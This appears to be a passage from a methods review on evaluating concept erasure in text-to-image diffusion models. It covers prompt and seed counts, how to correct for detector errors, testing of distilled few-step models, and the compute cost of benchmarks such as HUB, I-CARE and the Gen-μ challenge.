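HUB uses about 10,000 prompts per target to cover wordings that a few simple prompts would miss. Benitez Pereira and colleagues used one prompt per concept, then ran a small check of whether more prompts would change the results. They erased each of ten scenes with SPARE and, after each erasure, tested all ten scenes with ten prompts and four seeds, for a total of 4,000 images. The prompts asked for a scene at night, from the air, in heavy rain or without people, for example. The pattern of damage was nearly the same as with one prompt.

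These findings are compatible because they concern different failures. HUB uses large prompt sets to detect residual generation. A developer who must remove a character completely has a problem if even one common wording still produces it. If one prompt in 1,000 reliably brings the target back, a test with 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, while a test with 10,000 would include about ten such prompts. I-CARE measures the average damage to retained concepts. If an erasure has made a model worse at drawing basketball courts, most prompts for a basketball court will show it.

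The choice of prompts can also change which method appears to erase best. On the I2P prompts for unsafe content, Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest rate of flagged images, 16.0%, and Selective Amnesia was fifth of seven with 25.7%. On HUB's prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion fell to third with 33.9%, and Selective Amnesia rose to second with 32.7%. I2P and Safe Latent Diffusion come from the same team. However, the two prompt sets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that a benchmark needs thousands of prompts. Repeating the evaluation on small random samples of HUB's 10,000 prompts could test that.

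The I-CARE check is also limited. It covers one method and ten scenes, every prompt names the scene, and the researchers ran no statistical test because the sample was so small. After SPARE replaced "football field" with the moon, basketball courts looked like the moon with most prompts, but a request for a crowded court produced an ordinary crowded sports venue, so testing with only that prompt would have missed the damage.

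For an average score, it is usually better to add prompts than seeds. Suppose that a tester uses $P$ prompts with $S$ seeds each, that scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and that they vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$. The standard error of the average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{PS}}$$

If the standard deviation is 1 point between prompts ($\sigma_p$) and 3 points between seeds for the same prompt ($\sigma_s$), then 40 images from one prompt give a standard error of 1.1 points. Ten prompts with four seeds each give 0.6, and 40 prompts with one seed each give 0.5. But with one seed per prompt, the tester can't tell a prompt that always fails from one that fails occasionally. A sensible design would therefore use many prompts with one seed each to estimate the average, and then many seeds on fewer prompts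 to distinguish these cases.

### Correcting for detector errors

Detectors can make a successful erasure look like a failure. Suppose that a detector is right 83% of the time, whether or not the target is present, and that the target really appears in 5% of images. The detector finds it in 83% of those images and wrongly reports it in 17% of the rest:

$$0.05 \times 0.83 + 0.95 \times 0.17 = 0.203$$

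The tester would report a residual rate of about 20%, four times the true figure. If $o$ is the observed rate, $t$ is the share of images with the target that the detector recognises, and $f$ is the share of images without it that the detector wrongly flags, then the true rate is

$$p = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

In the example this gives $(0.203 - 0.17)/(0.83 - 0.17) = 0.05$.

HUB's detector is much more accurate than this at low rates. For characters, $t$ is 83.2% and $f$ is only 1.5%, so a true rate of 5% would be measured as 5.6%. The error is larger when the target is common. The original model's score for characters was 68.3%, which the formula corrects to about 82%. This pattern probably arises because the detector is instructed to answer "yes" only when it has no doubt.

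The correction assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for the images under test as for the images used to measure them. HUB's scores for artistic styles show that this assumption can fail. The detector found the target style in 3.8% of images after unlearning with Receler, but its false-positive rate for styles was 4.7%, so the formula gives an impossible true rate of −1.2%. The 4.7% figure comes from images of broad movements, so it probably doesn't carry over to individual painters.

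The error rates also vary between movements. For Impressionism, $t$ is 93.3% and $f$ is 8.1%, so a true rate of 5% would be measured as about 12%. For ukiyo-e, $t$ is 72.8% and $f$ is 0.3%, so the same true rate would be measured as about 4%. A correction based on the average error rates would be wrong for both movements.

Erasure can change the detector's accuracy. Suppose an altered model still draws Mickey Mouse in half of its images but distorts him so badly that HUB's detector recognises him in only 60% of those. The observed rate would be about 31%, and the usual correction would raise it to only 36%, so the method would appear to have erased much more than it did.

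Moon and colleagues accept that scores from large models may be imperfect in absolute terms, but believe they still capture differences between methods. This is reasonable if the detector's true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ are the same for every method, because the detector then multiplies all differences by $t - f$. Testers can check part of this assumption by labelling some images from each altered model by hand. When the target is rare, $f$ matters most, and nearly all images can be used to measure it because they don't contain the target. If $f$ is 1.5%, 500 such images would give an estimate with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

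Correction also makes the result less precise. With 1,000 images in the first example, the standard error rises from about 1.3 points for the observed 20.3% to 1.9 points for the corrected 5%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

### Equal forgetting and repeated runs

I-CARE tunes each of its three methods to a single setting to equalize them, but the methods still differ considerably in how much they forget. A tester could instead run each method at several strengths and plot how much it preserves against how much of the target remains. Suppose one method preserves 60% of related concepts when the target remains in 10% of images, and 75% when it remains in 20%. A straight line between these results gives 67.5% when the target remains in 15% of images. A second method that preserves 70% at that point would be slightly better. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning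 in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also compares trade-off curves, but only for its own choice of methods and tests.

Most trained methods use random noise, so running the same erasure twice produces two different models. UCE instead uses a formula that always gives the same weights for the same inputs. For the trained methods, generating more images from one model doesn't compensate for the lack of repeated runs. If an erasure's true success rate is around 50% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, then 1,000 images from one run give a standard error of about 5.2 points. Dividing the same number of images among five runs reduces it to about 2.7 points.

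Moon and colleagues repeated each HUB experiment on unsafe content five times with different seeds, and the standard deviations were below 3 percentage points. For ESD, the target proportion was 34.4% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With three targets and about 10,000 prompts each, image generation alone would produce a spread of up to 0.3 points, so these figures show no sign of variation between erasures.

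The repeats probably reused the same altered models. Selective Amnesia took almost 24 days of computing to suppress unsafe content once, so five runs would have taken about four months on a single graphics processor. If the repeats did reuse the same models, the test shows that HUB's image sets are large enough, but not that erasing the content again would give the same result.

### Models that draw in a few steps

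Developers increasingly distil image generators, which means training a faster model to draw in two to eight steps what the original draws in 50 to 100. Patel and colleagues found that existing erasure methods based on pairs of wanted and unwanted pictures work poorly on these faster models. Such methods usually train on errors in the predicted noise. In an ordinary diffusion model, this works because the noise error is proportional to the error in the model's estimate of the clean image:

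$$\lVert x_0 - f_\theta(x_t) \rVert_2^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $x_t$ is the noisy version, $f_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the clean image and $\alpha_t$ determines the amount of noise. Some distilled models use a different estimate, $c_{\text{skip}}x_t + c_{\text{out}}F_\theta(x_t)$, where $F_\theta$ is the ordinary estimate and the two coefficients change from step to step. If the noise prediction is perfect, $F_\theta$ equals $x_0$, but the model's estimate is $c_{\text{skip}}x_t + c_{\text{out}}x_0$, which generally differs from $x_0$. Training on the noise error may therefore change the picture in unintended ways unless $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 0 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 1. The size of the effect depends on how far the coefficients are from those values.

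Training directly on the image error did not solve the problem either. Patel and colleagues say this is because a few-step model must also give consistent estimates from one step to the next, and their method trains the model for that consistency.

Distillation is also a form of later training, so a systematic analysis should test it both before and after erasure. Distilling a model after erasure could bring the erased concept back. If the model is distilled first, erasure results from the slower base model may not apply. In one comparison, Patel and colleagues found that a few-step model produced unsafe images more often than its base model before any erasure. Testing both orders would take a lot of computing. The distillation procedures they cite took between 32 hours on a single A100 processor and 36 hours on 72 of them, while their own direct erasure took about 15 minutes on a smaller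 processor.

*Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn noise into a picture in one step. These models have no intermediate steps, so methods that intervene partway through denoising are difficult to apply to them. Choi and colleagues removed whole classes of pictures from generators trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did not use text prompts, so their experiments can't show whether a one-step model would misplace a colour or leave out an object when a prompt asks for several things.

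### The cost of testing every pair

To test every pair among $N$ concepts with $M$ methods and $S$ seeds, a team needs $N \times M$ erasures and $N^2 \times M \times S$ images. For each I-CARE list, $N$ is 100, $M$ is 3 and $S$ is 4, which gives 300 erasures and 120,000 images. Each further requirement multiplies the number of images. Using ten prompts instead of one multiplies it by ten, and testing each model again after fine-tuning doubles it. Running each erasure five times multiplies both the erasures and the images by five.

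With HUB's seven methods, 100 concepts and 20 seeds, a team would need 700 erasures and 1.4 million images. Benitez Pereira and colleagues estimate an hour and a half for 400 images, or about 13.5 seconds each, so generating the images alone would take about seven months on one processor. Running each erasure five times and testing again after fine-tuning would raise this to six years. A laboratory with 100 processors could finish in about three weeks, but few academic groups have that many available. Testing what happens when a second concept is erased after the first would take even longer, because 100 concepts form 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own altered model for every method.

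Benitez Pereira and colleagues consider full coverage the safest approach as long as no theory predicts which concepts an erasure will damage. But full coverage limited them to four seeds per concept, which can reveal only fairly severe damage to any one pair. Random sampling allows more seeds per concept but can miss the damaged concepts entirely. If an erasure severely damages five of 99 retained concepts and a tester examines a random 20 of them with many seeds, the test will estimate the average damage reasonably well but has a 32% chance of missing all five.

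A two-stage design would make better use of the same computing time. The tester first generates four images of each of the 99 concepts, then 50 new images of each of the ten that seem worst. This takes 896 images, whereas generating 54 of every concept would take 5,346. The second stage must use fresh seeds, because some of the ten will have looked bad only because of unlucky noise. The first stage could still miss a loss of two or three points, so the tester should also include a few randomly chosen concepts in the second.

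The best way to save time also depends on the method. In HUB, erasing an ordinary target took about 20 days with Selective Amnesia, 106 minutes with ESD and about six seconds with UCE. Generating four images of each of 100 concepts takes about 90 minutes by I-CARE's estimate. With Selective Amnesia, choosing fewer targets would therefore make more sense than skipping any retained concepts after such a long erasure. With UCE, generating the images takes almost all the time. A practical starting point would be full coverage with UCE and a two-stage test, and the team could then test the slower methods on a random sample of the same targets.

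Complete results for 20 targets would still leave gaps. If a concept is vulnerable to only one of 100 possible erasures, a random sample of 20 has an 80% chance of missing that erasure.

### How far shared tools go

Shared software already makes part of this work easier. The eval-unlearn library from Mansi and colleagues runs twelve techniques through the same procedure and records their full settings. Its nine measures include I2P, three kinds of attack, FID, the CLIP score on COCO captions, TIFA and a retention score for user-supplied prompts. This removes many of the differences in set-up that made earlier results hard to compare.

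The library still leaves the main choices to the user. Its default settings follow common conventions or the original papers, so the techniques don't necessarily remove concepts equally well. The retention score can only detect damage to concepts that the user included. Safe Latent Diffusion also runs on a different version of Stable Diffusion from the other eleven techniques, which makes its results harder to compare. None of the nine measures tests for resurgence, but the library accepts any custom model, so a researcher could fine-tune an altered model elsewhere and then rerun the tests.

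The public leaderboard covers only nudity, for which damage to closely related concepts is hardest to define. Mansi and colleagues plan to add more concepts, measures of speed and memory use, and support for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. Those plans would not fill the last three rows of the table, and both added models are already old.

In *Genm*, Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025) present the Gen-μ challenge, a competition at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision. They call their benchmark the first rigorous foundation for systematic evaluation in this field, although UnlearnCanvas, HUB and EraseBench were already public. Its main contribution is a common set of tests for erasing one concept, several at once or several in sequence. The sequential tests address one of the emptiest parts of the table.

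According to the Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge*, teams start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, choose one of three tasks, and submit either 20 models that have each forgotten one concept or a single model that has forgotten several. Testing one model that forgot concepts in sequence can show that an earlier erasure failed, but not how much the result depended on the order of the requests.

The challenge's final score is the harmonic mean of five accuracies. Three measure erasure, with direct, indirect and adversarial prompts, and two measure preservation, for concepts close to the target and for other concepts. A model that scores 95 on each erasure test and 50 on each preservation test gets a final score of 69.9, while one that scores 50 on erasure and 95 on preservation gets 61.7. The final score therefore favours strong erasure, as EraseBench's combined score does. Ties go to the model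 whose weights have changed least, but a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the images.

Existing benchmarks are also hard to merge. Benitez Pereira and colleagues worked out how to express UnlearnCanvas in I-CARE's terms, as one list of 80 concepts, each labeled as a style or an object. UnlearnCanvas's published heatmap would fit directly. HUB fits less well because each of its 33 targets has its own 100 related words. Testing every pair would require erasing those words too, with up to 3,300 erasures per method.

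Sharing images and altered models may save more work than sharing software. The I-CARE team published its precomputed results and kept image generation separate from scoring, so that others can repeat the analysis without repeating the erasures. Another team could apply a better detector to the same images, but it would need the altered models to test for resurgence or try new compound prompts.
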